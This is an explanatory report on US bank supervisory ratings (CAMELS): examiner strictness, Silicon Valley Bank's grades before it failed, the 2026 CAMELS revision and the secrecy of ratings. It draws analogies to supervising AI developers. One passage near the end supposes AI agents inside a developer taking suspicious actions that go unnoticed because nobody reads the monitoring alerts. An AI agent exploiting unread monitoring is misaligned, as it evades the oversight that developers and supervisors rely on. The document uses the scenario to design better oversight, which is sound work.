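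The effect on failure was about as large as the average failure rate. It was twice as large for banks in areas where house prices had fallen most (4.3 points against 2.1), which is consistent with strict examiners exposing real losses. Correia and colleagues infer that some banks were weak enough to close by federal standards but survived because a more lenient examiner examined them first. They don't claim to know which standard was right, or whether supervisors closed too many banks or too few.

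The saving to the FDIC is less certain. The estimate is based on 116 failed banks, and its margin of error just includes zero. It also measures the saving per failure, and the total may differ. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that strict supervision at least roughly doubled the failure rate while cutting the loss on each failure by less than half, so the FDIC's total bill up to 2013 may have risen. Some of the saving per failure probably arose because strict supervisors closed healthier banks, which cost less to wind up. The researchers roughly estimate that closing banks sooner explains at most about a third of the saving.

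This experiment covers only smaller state-chartered banks because only they alternate between federal and state examiners. National banks are supervised by a single federal agency, the OCC, so they have no state examiner. State-chartered banks with $10 billion or more in assets get joint or continuous examinations. A bank must also have been rated 1 or 2 to stay on the alternating schedule. Strictness could have quite different effects on a firm as large and complex as a frontier developer.

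### What banks do after a downgrade

A bad rating is meant to make a bank safer, and on average it does. In another natural experiment, *Noisy Experts?* compared similar banks that happened to get harsher or softer examiners. A rating one point worse raised a bank's capital ratio by 1.8 percentage points within a year and improved its next rating by 0.6 points. But it also cut loan growth by 9.7 percentage points, and the effects on capital and lending lasted two or three years. These figures reflect everything a tough examiner does, such as advising managers, so they don't isolate the effect of the rating.

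Higher capital, lower dividends and earlier recognition of losses are intended responses. Reduced lending is harder to classify. In the 2008 crisis, some of the lost loans would have gone to borrowers who could never repay, and preventing those loans was part of the purpose. But Correia and colleagues found that strictly supervised banks cut every type of lending, including business loans that had defaulted less often, and closed more branches. They think some sound borrowers probably lost credit too. By the end of 2018, the difference in lending was no longer detectable.

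*The Impact of Bank Supervision on Corporate Credit* (Ivanov and Wang, 2019) shows this side effect more clearly, though it studies downgrades of individual loans rather than CAMELS ratings of whole banks. Each year, federal examiners review large loans that several banks share and give each one a confidential grade. Ivanov and Wang compared similar loans reviewed by stricter and more lenient examiners. Within a year of a downgrade, banks had cut their lending commitments by about 12%. They also monitored the loans more closely and raised their own estimates of the risk, which is what supervisors want. But borrowers whose loans were downgraded were no more likely to fall behind on payments, so the cuts reflected the examiner's strictness more than the borrower's condition.

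Total credit fell most for small borrowers, by about 23 percentage points. Large borrowers could replace some of the money with loans from investors outside the banking system. In the published version, *Bank Supervision and Corporate Credit Supply* (2024), publicly traded companies made up for the loss in the capital markets, while smaller private companies had to draw on their cash. Neither the borrowers nor the outside investors knew the grades, so the results also show that a grade can change a bank's behaviour without being made public.

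Banks may reduce risk only while they are under scrutiny. After the European Central Bank (ECB) announced a review of large banks' assets, those banks sold risky securities and then bought them back when the review ended, according to *Stressed Banks?*. Lenders outside the banking system took on some of the risk the banks had shed. An AI developer could similarly pause a risky internal project until the examiners left, or move it to an unrated partner.

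Stricter supervision doesn't always reduce lending. Granja and Leuz, in *The Death of a Regulator*, studied savings banks that passed to stricter supervisors when the government abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision. These banks increased their small-business lending by roughly 10% on average, especially those that already had plenty of capital or changed how they were managed. Ivanov and Wang suggest this is because supervision of a whole bank can improve its management and free it to lend elsewhere, whereas a downgrade of one loan mainly gives the bank a reason to shrink that loan.

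Agarwal and colleagues found that in states where examiners' ratings were harder to predict from banks' accounts, banks held more capital and lent less, even before any downgrade. This is a correlation across states and years, and some people would welcome the extra caution. An AI developer facing similar uncertainty might delay a safe model in case it drew a harsh examiner.

### Keeping examiners consistent

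Ratings that trigger penalties need to be calibrated so that a 3 means the same thing whoever gives it. The ECB does this partly by formula, as the head of its supervisory board explains in Buch (2025), *Comments on the paper by Sumit Agarwal, Bernardo Morais, Amit Seru*. Software first calculates a score from a bank's data, and supervisors can then adjust it only within a set range. A separate directorate compares the results with those of similar banks to find outliers. A supervisor of AI developers couldn't calculate scores this way without standard safety data from them, but it could have every team grade the same past cases and discuss where they disagree.

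Comparing examiners with one another can't correct a mistake they all make. Buch cites ECB research finding that supervisors with shared concerns tended to adjust scores in similar ways. This eases concern about random disagreement, but the generous ratings before 2008 were an error that examiners shared.

Rotating examiners stops a firm from keeping a lenient one for years, but it doesn't make any single grade more accurate, and a predictable schedule gives firms time to prepare. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became more lenient overall when state-chartered banks went from being examined by both federal and state supervisors every year to being examined by each in turn. Researchers could use rotation to measure differences between supervisors only because there were thousands of banks. A supervisor that rated six AI developers once a year would have sixty ratings after a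 decade, far too few to detect a consistent difference of 0.135 points between examiners. If a developer's grade changed when its lead examiner did, nobody could tell whether the new examiner or a change at the developer was responsible.

With so few AI developers, a second opinion would be more useful because it measures disagreement directly. In the reviews of shared loans that Ivanov and Wang describe, two examiners from different federal agencies rate each loan independently, and a third breaks any tie. Rating every firm this way would be costly for thousands of banks but affordable for half a dozen developers. The second team should come from another agency if possible, since the gap between federal and state examiners suggests colleagues share habits. It should also be able to request its own evidence. In the loan reviews, the first examiner assembles the file the others use, so a second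 examiner may catch a harsh judgement but can easily miss a document the first never requested.

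## Silicon Valley Bank's ratings before it failed in 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023, a day after its customers withdrew $42 billion. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and California's state banking department supervised it jointly. Seven weeks after the failure, the Federal Reserve published the bank's normally secret ratings along with a review of its own supervision. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) to the review cautions that staff wrote the review with hindsight and in about six weeks.

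### The grades, date by date

The Federal Reserve's published list of ratings by date shows that Silicon Valley Bank had a composite rating of 2 until 17 August 2022, then a 3 for almost seven months until it failed. Correia, Luck and Verner describe the bank as having a 2 before it collapsed, which was true only until the downgrade.

| Date of report | Composite | Management | Liquidity | Market risk | Capital, asset quality and earnings |
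|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 March 2017 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 each |
| 14 February 2018 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 each |
| 6 March 2019 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 each |
| 13 April 2020 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 each |
| 3 May 2021 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 each |
| 17 August 2022 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 each |

The Federal Reserve rated the bank's parent company separately, giving it a composite of 2 in June 2017, June 2018, April 2019, May 2020 and July 2021. The parent then moved to the rating system for companies with more than $100 billion in assets, which has four grades and no composite. On 17 August 2022, it received the top grade for capital, the second for liquidity and the third, "Deficient-1", for governance and controls. Examiners confirmed the capital grade on 11 October. When the bank failed, neither it nor its parent had a composite of 2.

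Even after the correction, the ratings were too favorable, though by less. A supervisor who treats every 3 as a warning would have flagged the bank, but a 3 officially means that failure is unlikely. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) concluded that even the final ratings did not match the bank's true condition.

First Republic Bank, which failed that May, was a clearer case of ratings missing a bank's problems. Its composite rating was 2 from 2018 until it failed, and examiners raised its liquidity grade to 1 in 2021 even though it relied on uninsured deposits, according to RegReport's *First Republic Bank was rated 2 throughout four years* (2023).

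### What was happening at the bank

The assets of the bank's parent company grew by 271% between the end of 2018 and the end of 2021, compared with 29% for the banking industry, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. Start-ups were raising large sums from investors and depositing them at the bank. Uninsured depositors have the most reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble, and 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured by the end of 2022, compared with an average of 41% at other large banks.

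The bank put much of this money into long-dated, government-backed bonds, which were very unlikely to default but would lose market value if interest rates rose. It classified most of them as "held to maturity", which let it record them at their original cost and keep unrealised losses off its balance sheet. The held-to-maturity bonds had an average duration of 6.2 years, so a one-percentage-point rise in rates would cut their value by roughly 6%. Between March and December 2022, the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from 0.25% to 4.5%. The unrealised loss on these bonds grew from $1.3 billion at the end of 2021 to $15.2 billion a year later, almost as much as the bank's $15.5 billion of equity. The bank's managers expected rates to fall again and had removed the hedges that protected it against a rise.

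On 8 March 2023, the parent announced that it had sold $21 billion of other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion from investors. The next day, customers withdrew a quarter of the bank's deposits, and on 10 March they asked to withdraw another $100 billion. By comparison, customers withdrew $19 billion from Washington Mutual over sixteen days in 2008, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*.

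Most outsiders missed the danger too. On 1 March 2023, twelve stock analysts rated shares in the bank's parent company a "buy", eleven a "hold" and one a "sell". Short sellers, however, had been increasing their bets against the company since April 2022.

### What examiners had written down

Examiners knew about many of the bank's weaknesses. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, which are formal instructions to fix a problem. That was about three times as many as similar firms had.

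In March 2019, examiners wrote that the bank's funding came from a narrow group of customers and could be volatile at short notice. They told it to manage this risk better, but still rated its liquidity 1 because it had ample sources of funds. In May 2021, they wrote that growth was outpacing risk management, but again rated liquidity 1, noting that liquid assets made up 51% of total assets. They focused on how much the bank could sell and paid too little attention to how quickly its customers could withdraw their money.

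A more thorough liquidity examination, begun in August 2021, found that the bank's stress test was too mild and its plan for a funding emergency was inadequate. It produced six findings that November. Nine months later, supervisors lowered the liquidity grade, but only from 1 to 2. By then the bank was failing its own revised stress test. At the end of August 2022, it was about $18 billion short of what it would need to survive thirty days of stress, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG is the parent company). Managers and supervisors both called this an "operational" shortfall. In October, managers changed the test's assumptions, which cut the thirty-day requirement by about $13 billion without adding any cash.

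Interest-rate risk followed a similar pattern. The bank had two main measures of this risk. One forecast interest income over the next year and suggested that rising rates would increase it. The other estimated the long-term effect of rate changes on the value of the bank's assets minus its liabilities. The bank had breached its own limits on this second measure on and off since 2017. Examiners saw the breaches in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but raised concerns only as advice or in spoken remarks. In April 2022, managers made the long-term measure look better by assuming deposits would stay longer.

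That June, a Federal Reserve surveillance team listed the parent among the firms with the largest unrealised losses relative to capital. The parent was larger than any firm ranked above it, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*. The examiners assigned to the bank nevertheless confirmed a 2 for market risk in August and proposed another 2 on 11 October. The bank then told them that its interest income would fall, which contradicted its model, and on 1 November they settled on a 3. They planned to issue that rating in the first quarter of 2023, but the bank failed before they could.

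Good grades had also reduced scrutiny. The Federal Reserve found that examiners reviewed liquidity lightly partly because it was rated 1, and that years of satisfactory market-risk grades made a full review of interest-rate risk seem less urgent. Supervisors postponed that review until the third quarter of 2023 so they could examine governance and liquidity first. A mistakenly good grade can therefore go uncorrected because it reduces the scrutiny that would reveal the mistake.

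The downgrade to a 3 had consequences, but none addressed the bonds. In September 2022, the Federal Reserve declared the bank and its parent not well managed, which restricted their purchases of financial companies. Supervisors also drafted an informal agreement that would have required the board to correct weaknesses in governance and risk management, but they had not finalized it when the bank failed.

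### How supervisors reacted at other banks

Like Silicon Valley Bank, other banks had unrealised losses on their bonds. *How (in)effective was bank supervision during the 2022 Monetary Tightening?* (Gopalan and Granja, 2024) used the confidential ratings of all US commercial banks from late 2020 to early 2023 to test whether examiners noticed these losses. Examiners visit about 15% of banks each quarter, mostly on a schedule fixed in advance, so the banks they visited before and after interest rates began to rise were broadly comparable. The study sorted banks into five groups by the maturity of their bonds.

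Before the second quarter of 2022, examiners downgraded market risk at about 6% of the banks they examined in each exposure group. Afterwards, they downgraded it at 16% of those in the most exposed group and 8% of those in the least exposed. More exposed banks also got more liquidity downgrades than less exposed banks, but a similar number for capital, asset quality, management and earnings. This suggests that examiners were responding to interest-rate risk rather than general weakness.

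But they were late, because bond prices had been falling for months, and the median bank already had unrealised losses of about 1% of its assets by the end of March 2022. The composite rating did not respond significantly to interest-rate exposure, so exposed banks mostly avoided the penalties that depend on that rating.

Examiners at other banks also overlooked the weaknesses that caused Silicon Valley Bank to fail. They began to penalise losses on bonds carried at market value in the second quarter of 2022, but did not significantly penalise losses on held-to-maturity bonds until the first quarter of 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed. They were also not significantly more likely to downgrade banks with many uninsured deposits. Because riskier banks may attract different depositors, Gopalan and Granja also studied banks near branches of Wells Fargo. Regulators had capped Wells Fargo's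 size, which pushed large deposits to nearby banks for reasons unrelated to those banks' own risk. Gopalan and Granja again found no significant response from examiners, though some of their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large one.

Downgrades seem to have reduced risk a little. Three quarters after a downgrade for liquidity or market risk, the share of a bank's bonds maturing in more than fifteen years was about one percentage point lower, though some banks might have reduced that share anyway. Gopalan and Granja estimate that if examiners had started downgrading banks two quarters earlier, unrealised losses at the end of 2022 would have been $9.44 billion smaller, or about 1% of the core capital of the banks that would have been downgraded. Earlier downgrades would have achieved little unless supervisors had also forced banks to act on them.

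### Why the grades moved so late

Slow procedure is the best-documented explanation. A new supervisory team considered downgrading governance in the autumn of 2021 but held off because the previous team had given satisfactory grades only months earlier. Federal Reserve Board staff let the new team postpone the ratings by six months to gather more evidence. This explains the late management grade well but the liquidity grade less well, because supervisors had not proposed lowering liquidity to a 3 even in January 2023, according to the Federal Reserve OIG.

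The bank had a new supervisory team because it had outgrown the group of banks with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets, to which it belonged until 2021. Its examiners in that group may have had little experience of large, complex banks. While the bank's assets more than doubled between 2017 and 2020, its scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40%, partly because supervisors judged it low-risk and cancelled five examinations during the pandemic. The new team was not fully staffed until August 2022. In 2018, after a change in the law, the Federal Reserve had raised the threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which it later concluded had delayed tougher oversight of the bank by at least three years.

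Staff also told the reviewers that they had felt pressure since 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticising them. No formal policy required this, and the reviewers admitted that the pressure's effect was hard to judge. Staff who had just missed a failure also had a reason to blame policy. But an episode in early 2021 supports their account. Examiners told the bank that they would pursue an enforcement action over its weak information technology, then dropped the action because they thought policymakers would not back it. The inspector general found that the examiners had also considered lowering the management grade to 3 at the time, a fact that the Federal Reserve's own review had missed.

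Critics at congressional hearings blamed a preoccupation with process. Kupiec (2023) told senators that virtually all the corrections demanded by supervisors were about models, procedures and internal limits, and that none addressed the bank's actual liquidity risk or the financial cost of its interest-rate risk. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) compared such examinations to management consulting. The criticism fits the team that took over in 2021, which gave the bank a 3 for poor governance while its bond losses grew, but not the earlier team, which kept the management grade at 2 despite seeing poor risk management because the bank's financial results were good. More attention to financial results would not have helped if examiners had kept looking at profits and liquid assets.

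Explanations specific to Silicon Valley Bank can't fully account for the delay, because Gopalan and Granja found that examiners reacted late across the banking system, including at banks that had not changed category. State examiners were no slower than federal ones. Examiners may have shared an outdated idea of where the danger was. In 2019, the model that guided how they spent their time on the bank recommended 3,920 hours on credit risk and 50 on liquidity.

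### Slow decay and sudden danger

Defenders of the ratings can reply that such misses are rare in the data on failed banks. Tougher grading in 2022 would also have caused false alarms. Gopalan and Granja cite an estimate that almost 190 banks would have risked insolvency if half of their uninsured depositors had withdrawn their money. Only a handful of banks failed in 2023. But counts of banks don't reflect how much a large bank's failure can cost. Silicon Valley Bank had $209 billion in assets, and the FDIC expected to lose about $16 billion on it.

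The failure shows that ratings work badly when a bank changes faster than supervisors grade it, though not that ratings are useless. Loans usually take years to go bad, so yearly grades can track the decline. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors met the required examination schedule and carried out more than thirty additional examinations, yet more than fifteen months passed between the bank's last two sets of grades. The May 2021 grades came from an examination that began in November 2020, when the bank was about half the size it would be by the next set.

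Supervisors already had much of the information they needed but lacked a quick way to change the grade in response, so more examinations alone would not have solved this. A supervisor of AI developers could decide in advance which events, such as a failed safety test, would immediately reopen a grade. A similar rule for failed liquidity tests would have reopened Silicon Valley Bank's grade in July 2022, eight months before the run.

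## The management grade and the 2026 revision of CAMELS

Management was the only component that examiners graded 3 when they downgraded Silicon Valley Bank in August 2022. In 2026 the FFIEC rewrote the CAMELS text, and one of its main aims was to reduce that component's influence.

### What examiners look at, and why banks object

The 1996 text lists twelve factors for examiners to consider when they grade management. Most concern how the bank controls its risks: whether the board oversees the business properly, whether managers plan for new products and changing conditions, and whether audits, internal controls and risk reports are reliable. Other factors are whether one person dominates the bank, whether executives take excessive pay or profit from side deals, whether capable successors are ready, and whether managers act on criticism from auditors and supervisors.

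The instruction to give management "special consideration" in the composite seems to have had an effect. According to the FFIEC, the agencies analysed ratings from 2000 to 2025 and found that management appeared to influence the composite more than any other component, especially in recent years. Agarwal and colleagues found that examiners give it nearly half the total weight. But these findings don't prove that examiners overweight management. One of the twelve factors in the management grade is the bank's overall performance and risk profile, so the grade partly summarises the other five components. It would track the composite even if examiners gave it no extra weight.

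Banks complain that the management grade is subjective. Examiners can judge asset quality from the share of loans in default, but they have no comparable figure for the quality of a board. *Shifting Sands in Supervision*, published by the Bank Policy Institute, the large banks' trade association, makes this complaint and argues that examiners use the grade to dictate how banks operate, because a bank that ignores their instructions may get a poor grade however strong its finances are.

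Banks also complain about double counting. The 1996 text also tells examiners to consider management's ability to control risk when they grade each of the other five components. If a bank has a poor plan for a funding emergency, examiners can lower its liquidity grade, lower its management grade for the same fault, and then give the management grade extra weight in the composite. Jonathan Gould, who heads the national-bank regulator, the OCC, agreed with the banks on this point in a May statement from the OCC (2026). Examiners also often count findings from specialist reviews, such as those of information technology or money-laundering controls, towards the management grade, even when the problems found pose little threat to the bank's finances.

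Bankers once defended the management grade as the right place to assess risk management. When the FFIEC proposed adding market risk as a sixth component, most of the 47 comment letters said examiners already covered risk management well enough under that grade, according to American Banker's *Bankers Criticize Plan to Add New Risk Standard to Camel*.

### The May proposal

On 19 May 2026, the FFIEC proposed to keep the six components and the five-point scale but tie poor grades to "material financial risk". The table shows the changes that most affect the management grade.

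| | 1996 text | May 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Management's place in the composite | "Special consideration" | No special treatment |
| Succession, responsiveness to auditors and supervisors, and service to the community | Count towards the management grade | Removed from the list |
| The bank's overall performance | Counts towards the management grade | Removed, because other grades cover it |
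| Management grade of 3 or worse | No financial threshold | Generally requires weak risk management that results in material financial risk |
| Composite of 3 | Can reflect managers' inability or unwillingness to fix problems in time | Requires poor financial performance, or inadequate risk management that results in material financial risk |
| Factors not on the list | Examiners may consider them | Only for exceptional circumstances or evolving business practices, with a written explanation |

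Under the proposal's exceptions, examiners could still give management a 3 if the bank's financial reports were unreliable, if it had failed to safeguard assets, or if it had significantly broken the law. The threshold also requires only a risk, not an actual loss. But the FFIEC did not define "material financial risk", so examiners would have to decide how large and how likely a possible loss must be.

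The FFIEC also asked whether a poor management grade should be rare when a bank's other grades are all satisfactory, and whether examiners should have to give extra justification in such cases. Silicon Valley Bank had this combination of grades in August 2022. Because its examiners had just judged its liquidity and market risk satisfactory, they might have struggled to show that weak management had created a material financial risk. But an instruction to look for such risks might have led them to the bond losses sooner.

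The FFIEC expected that the changes would let managers concentrate on their largest risks and allow some banks to lend more. It acknowledged that banks might neglect risk controls that no longer affected their ratings. It also acknowledged that the ratings might become less informative, but thought this unlikely.

### The December revision

The FFIEC issued the final revision on 4 December 2026. Its chair, Michelle Bowman, who is also the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that clear and specific factors would help examiners and banks focus on material risks. The FFIEC confirmed that the final text concentrates on factors that materially affect a bank's financial condition and risk profile. It did not list the changes it had made since May, so it is unclear from the announcement whether the final text drops "special consideration" and whether succession and responsiveness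 to supervisors still count.

The agencies must still adopt the revision. Gould said on the day of the announcement that the OCC expected to issue its own proposal shortly, Newsroom America reported. In May, he had argued that the draft did too little about double counting and that no single component should normally drive the composite, so the OCC may try to limit the management grade further. If the agencies adopt the revision at different times, a 3 could temporarily have different meanings at national and state-chartered banks.

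Supervision was already moving in this direction. In August, the OCC and the FDIC finalised separate standards that direct examiners to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*).

### Is poor management an early warning?

The May proposal drew about 80 comments, and Banking Dive reported that they overwhelmingly asked for more detail on what "material financial risk" meant. Both supporters and opponents wanted that detail. According to American Banker's *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (2026), the head of the New York Credit Union Association warned that leaving the term undefined could preserve the examiner discretion that the FFIEC wanted to limit.

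The banks' case for the threshold depends largely on the consequences of a downgrade. They think the penalties for a 3 should result from danger to the bank, not from faulty paperwork. The Bank Policy Institute wanted the FFIEC to abolish the management grade or replace it with a grade for operational risks and internal controls. It argued that governance should affect ratings only through its demonstrated effect on material financial risk.

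Peter Sullivan, general counsel of Flagstar Bank, argued that the ratings now carry binding consequences even though the standards behind them have never been through the formal process for making federal rules. He urged the agencies either to put the standards through that process or to make the ratings an internal tool again. An AI supervisor would face the same choice if it attached penalties to its grades.

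Critics of the proposal reply that financial measures reveal bad management too late. Rossi (2026), in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, argues that weak risk controls come before excessive risk-taking, citing Washington Mutual and Signature Bank as examples. At Signature, the FDIC's inspector general found severe weaknesses in risk management and long delays in responding to supervisors' criticisms. Under the May proposal, such delays would no longer count as a separate factor. David Herndon, the Kansas bank commissioner, called management the most important component and objected to dropping two factors, succession and the board's willingness to act on minor recommendations. The historian Sean Vanatta wrote that supervision has been most valuable when supervisors acted on risks that were still ambiguous and not yet material.

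Examples of badly run banks that failed don't show that a management grade can predict which banks will fail, because many badly run banks survive. A proper test would compare banks with identical grades on the other five components and check whether those with worse management grades later got into more trouble. The agencies have the data to do this, since they used 25 years of ratings to study management's influence on the composite. But the FFIEC discussed the proposal's costs and benefits only qualitatively and included no such test.

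Indirect evidence gives the banks some support. The fixed-weight composite that Agarwal and colleagues tested gave management less weight than examiners do, and it predicted the next quarter's loan problems slightly better than the examiners' composite did. This suggests examiners give management too much weight, at least for short-range forecasts, but one quarter is too short to test an early warning.

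Correia and colleagues found that ratings were least accurate at predicting failures four to five years ahead, which weakens the case for the management grade. Composites depend heavily on management, so they should have predicted distant failures well if examiners reliably noticed bad management years before it caused losses.

One possible reason is that examiners grade managers partly by results, as Silicon Valley Bank's earlier examiners did. Such a grade can't give much early warning. The FFIEC's proposal to drop overall performance from the list of factors might therefore make the management grade more useful. Requiring a material financial risk before examiners give a 3 could have the opposite effect, depending on how they interpret the requirement.

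Some critics suggested ways to make the judgement more rigorous without waiting for the finances to deteriorate. James Hunsanger of Michigan State University Federal Credit Union proposed letting examiners act on objective evidence that a weakness is reasonably likely to create a material financial risk if left alone. Rossi would add a separate component for risk management, based on measures such as the number and severity of supervisory findings, the qualifications of the board's risk committee, and turnover among senior risk staff. *In the CAMELS system, the problem is measurement, not management* (Scott, 2026) likewise calls for agreed evidence protocols and metrics. Such measures would make grades easier to compare, but some are less objective than they look. For instance, supervisors decide how many findings to issue, so a bank with a stricter examiner would score worse.

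### How more large banks became "well managed"

The Federal Reserve had already relaxed a similar standard in its separate rating system for the largest banking groups, which grades each company on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. The two lowest of the four grades are Deficient-1 and Deficient-2. Under the old rule, a company with a single Deficient-1 lost its "well managed" status and faced restrictions on acquisitions. The Federal Reserve's board voted six to one to change this on 5 November 2025, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) reported. A company can now have one Deficient-1 and still count as well managed, but it loses that status if it has a second Deficient-1 or any Deficient-2.

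In November 2024, the Federal Reserve reported that about two-thirds of large domestic companies had at least one deficient grade. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, observers widely assumed that most of the deficient grades were for governance and controls, because most companies met expectations for capital planning and liquidity. The new rule took effect on 16 January 2026. By 31 January, about 80% of large companies counted as well managed, the highest share in the public data according to *LFI revamp gives banks best ratings yet*.

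The new criteria probably explain only part of the increase in the share of companies counted as well managed. Federal Reserve staff estimated that the rule would reduce the number that were not well managed from 17 to 7 out of 36, according to Particle.news' *Fed Finalizes Overhaul of Large-Bank Ratings, Allowing One Deficient Mark*. That would raise the well-managed share from 53% to 81% without any company changing how it was run. The earlier rise, from about a third to 53%, happened under the old rule, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same companies. Banks may have improved, or supervisors may have become more lenient. The number of formal supervisory findings also halved.

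Governor Michael Barr, who cast the dissenting vote, said that the Federal Reserve had in effect redefined "well managed" in a way that would weaken oversight, according to *Fed Finalizes Revisions to Rating System for Large Financial Institutions*. Bowman defended the change on the grounds that a rating should reflect a company's overall safety and soundness, not an isolated deficiency in one component (quoted in regreport.info's *Controversial rating framework easing 'well-managed' score for large BHCs finalized by Fed*, 2025). But a single deficiency can be the important one, as with Silicon Valley Bank's parent company, which had only one Deficient-1, for governance and controls, and would have passed the new test.

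Someone who saw only the published percentages could conclude that large banks had become much better run. A supervisor of AI developers would probably revise its criteria often because the technology changes quickly. To keep its grades comparable, it could rate every developer under both the old and new criteria for a year after each revision. This would be modest work with only half a dozen companies.

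### A safety rating has no capital ratio

A rating of an AI developer's safety practices would consist almost entirely of the kind of judgement behind the management grade. Examiners would assess whether the board hears about bad test results, whether safety staff can delay a launch, and whether the company corrects the faults it finds. They could also use some figures, such as scores on tests for dangerous capabilities or the time the company takes to fix a security flaw.

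None of these figures can substitute for a capital ratio. Capital absorbs losses from any source, including those that neither the bank nor its examiners foresaw, so a bank with plenty of it may survive even if examiners have misjudged its managers. An AI developer has no comparable reserve against a catastrophe, and a good test result covers only the dangers that somebody thought to test for.

The banks' complaint about subjectivity would therefore be stronger in AI. A bank with a poor management grade can cite strong capital and earnings as evidence that the examiner is wrong, while a developer would have little independent evidence of this kind. But a supervisor that copied the FFIEC's threshold would have to demonstrate material harm or a quantified risk. Serious AI risks may produce no measurable harm until an accident happens, so the supervisor might rate almost every developer 1 or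 2 until then.

Hunsanger's standard would suit AI better. Before giving a developer a 3, an examiner would have to explain in writing how a particular weakness could lead to serious harm. Suppose a developer's monitoring system flags suspicious actions by AI agents working inside the company, but nobody reads the alerts. Before any harm occurred, the examiner could describe what an agent might do unnoticed and how much damage could follow. The developer could challenge that reasoning, and a second team of examiners could check it.

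## Why bank ratings are secret, and what happened when they leaked

In banking, a second opinion on a rating can come only from another regulator, because outsiders never see the rating.

### Who owns a rating

American regulators treat an examination report, and the rating in it, as their own property, even when the copy is in the bank's files. Community Banking Connections' *Confidential Supervisory Information Disclosure Rules* (2013), a Federal Reserve guide for small banks, lists the people a bank may show the report to: the directors, officers and employees of the bank and its parent company and, on certain conditions, its lawyers and accountants. The bank needs written permission to tell anyone else, including insurers, creditors, shareholders, customers and possible buyers. If federal and state examiners examined the bank jointly, they own the report jointly and both must give permission.

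Anyone who reveals a rating without permission may face prosecution under a general law against stealing or misusing federal property. The legal basis for this is weaker than it sounds. *Are Banking Regulators Special?* (Tahyar, 2018) explains that Congress made it a crime for examiners to reveal the results of an examination but never explicitly forbade banks to do so. The ban on banks comes from a late-1960s regulation that declared the reports the regulators' property. Tahyar, a lawyer at Davis Polk, suspects that regulators relied on the property law because they had no other authority to cite.

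In August 2026, the OCC (2026) proposed to remove the reference to criminal penalties from its rules, because recent court decisions had left it unclear when prosecutors could use the property law. It would still refer extraordinary cases to the Justice Department. The OCC also conceded that its current rules give too much weight to secrecy and too little to holding the agency accountable.

The FDIC had proposed similar changes in June. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) compares the two plans. Both would let banks share supervisory information with affiliates, service providers and a few potential merger partners without asking first. Both would open up most records after 25 years, when the OCC thinks there is little risk of discouraging frank discussion. Neither would let a bank make its current rating public.

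The OCC's plan also distinguishes a bank's own documents from the regulator's opinion of them. A bank could still share a business plan stored on its own computers, but the copy it sent to examiners would be confidential. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could publish its own safety tests but not its rating.

Regulators are tightening security while they relax the rules on sharing. In July 2026 they said they would limit the sending and storage of highly sensitive examination data, partly by reviewing it at the bank instead, and would tell banks within 72 hours if data was compromised (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*).

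### When insurers asked for ratings

In February 2005, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC and the Office of Thrift Supervision jointly warned banks not to reveal their ratings. They did so because some insurers were asking banks for their CAMELS ratings, or requiring them, before selling liability cover for directors and officers (OCC, 2005). The agencies also asked the association of state insurance commissioners to tell insurers to stop. *Non-Public Supervisory Information* (FDIC, 2005), the covering letter, reminded banks of the criminal penalties for disclosure.

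The insurers had a good reason to ask for the ratings. These policies pay out when people sue a bank's leaders, so the insurer's risk depends mostly on how well those leaders run the bank. Examiners had already graded that, using records no insurer could see.

A bank could have refused to share its rating, but the insurer would have learned something from the refusal. Prescott (2008) argues in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* that letting banks publish their ratings is effectively the same as making supervisors publish them all.

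Suppose equal numbers of banks have each grade from 1 (best) to 5, and outsiders treat any bank that stays silent as average, a 3. Banks rated 1 will publish so that they aren't taken for 3s. The average among the silent banks is then 3.5, so banks rated 2 publish as well. That moves the average to 4, which gives the 3s a reason to publish, and then the 4s. Only the 5s stay silent, so outsiders can infer that any silent bank is a 5. This holds if banks can't fake a grade, which is realistic if the regulator can confirm it.

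Tahyar asks why banks shouldn't have the option of making their ratings public. Prescott answers that disclosure would soon stop being optional. AI developers might lose the choice even sooner, because about half a dozen of them compete for the same customers.

### What banks tell examiners

Examiners can't see everything that happens in a bank, so they depend on what its managers tell them. Regulators have long argued that managers would tell them less if examination results became public. Andrew Hove, a former vice chairman of the FDIC, told Congress in 1999 that banks need to know their information will stay in the strictest confidence.

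Prescott turned this into an economic argument, which *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* (Prescott and Slivinski, 2009) sets out without the mathematics. A bank that admits a problem has to deal with the supervisor. If the supervisor publishes its findings, the bank also faces the market's reaction, which gives it more reason to hide problems. Well-run banks have little to hide and will cooperate either way, but troubled banks, whose information the supervisor needs most, will hold back.

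Suppose a bank discovers a large loss on its loans. If it tells the examiners, tighter supervision will cost it $4 million. If it hides the loss, they have a 40% chance of finding it, and if they do, the bank will pay the $4 million plus a $10 million fine. If the supervisor publishes ratings, lenders and depositors will charge the bank another $6 million, whether the bank reports the loss or the examiners find it.

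| Expected cost to the bank | Rating stays secret | Rating is published |
|---|---|---|
| Admit the loss | $4 million | $10 million |
| Hide the loss | 40% of $14 million = $5.6 million | 40% of $20 million = $8 million |

Under secrecy, the bank does better by admitting the loss. Under publication, it does better by hiding it.

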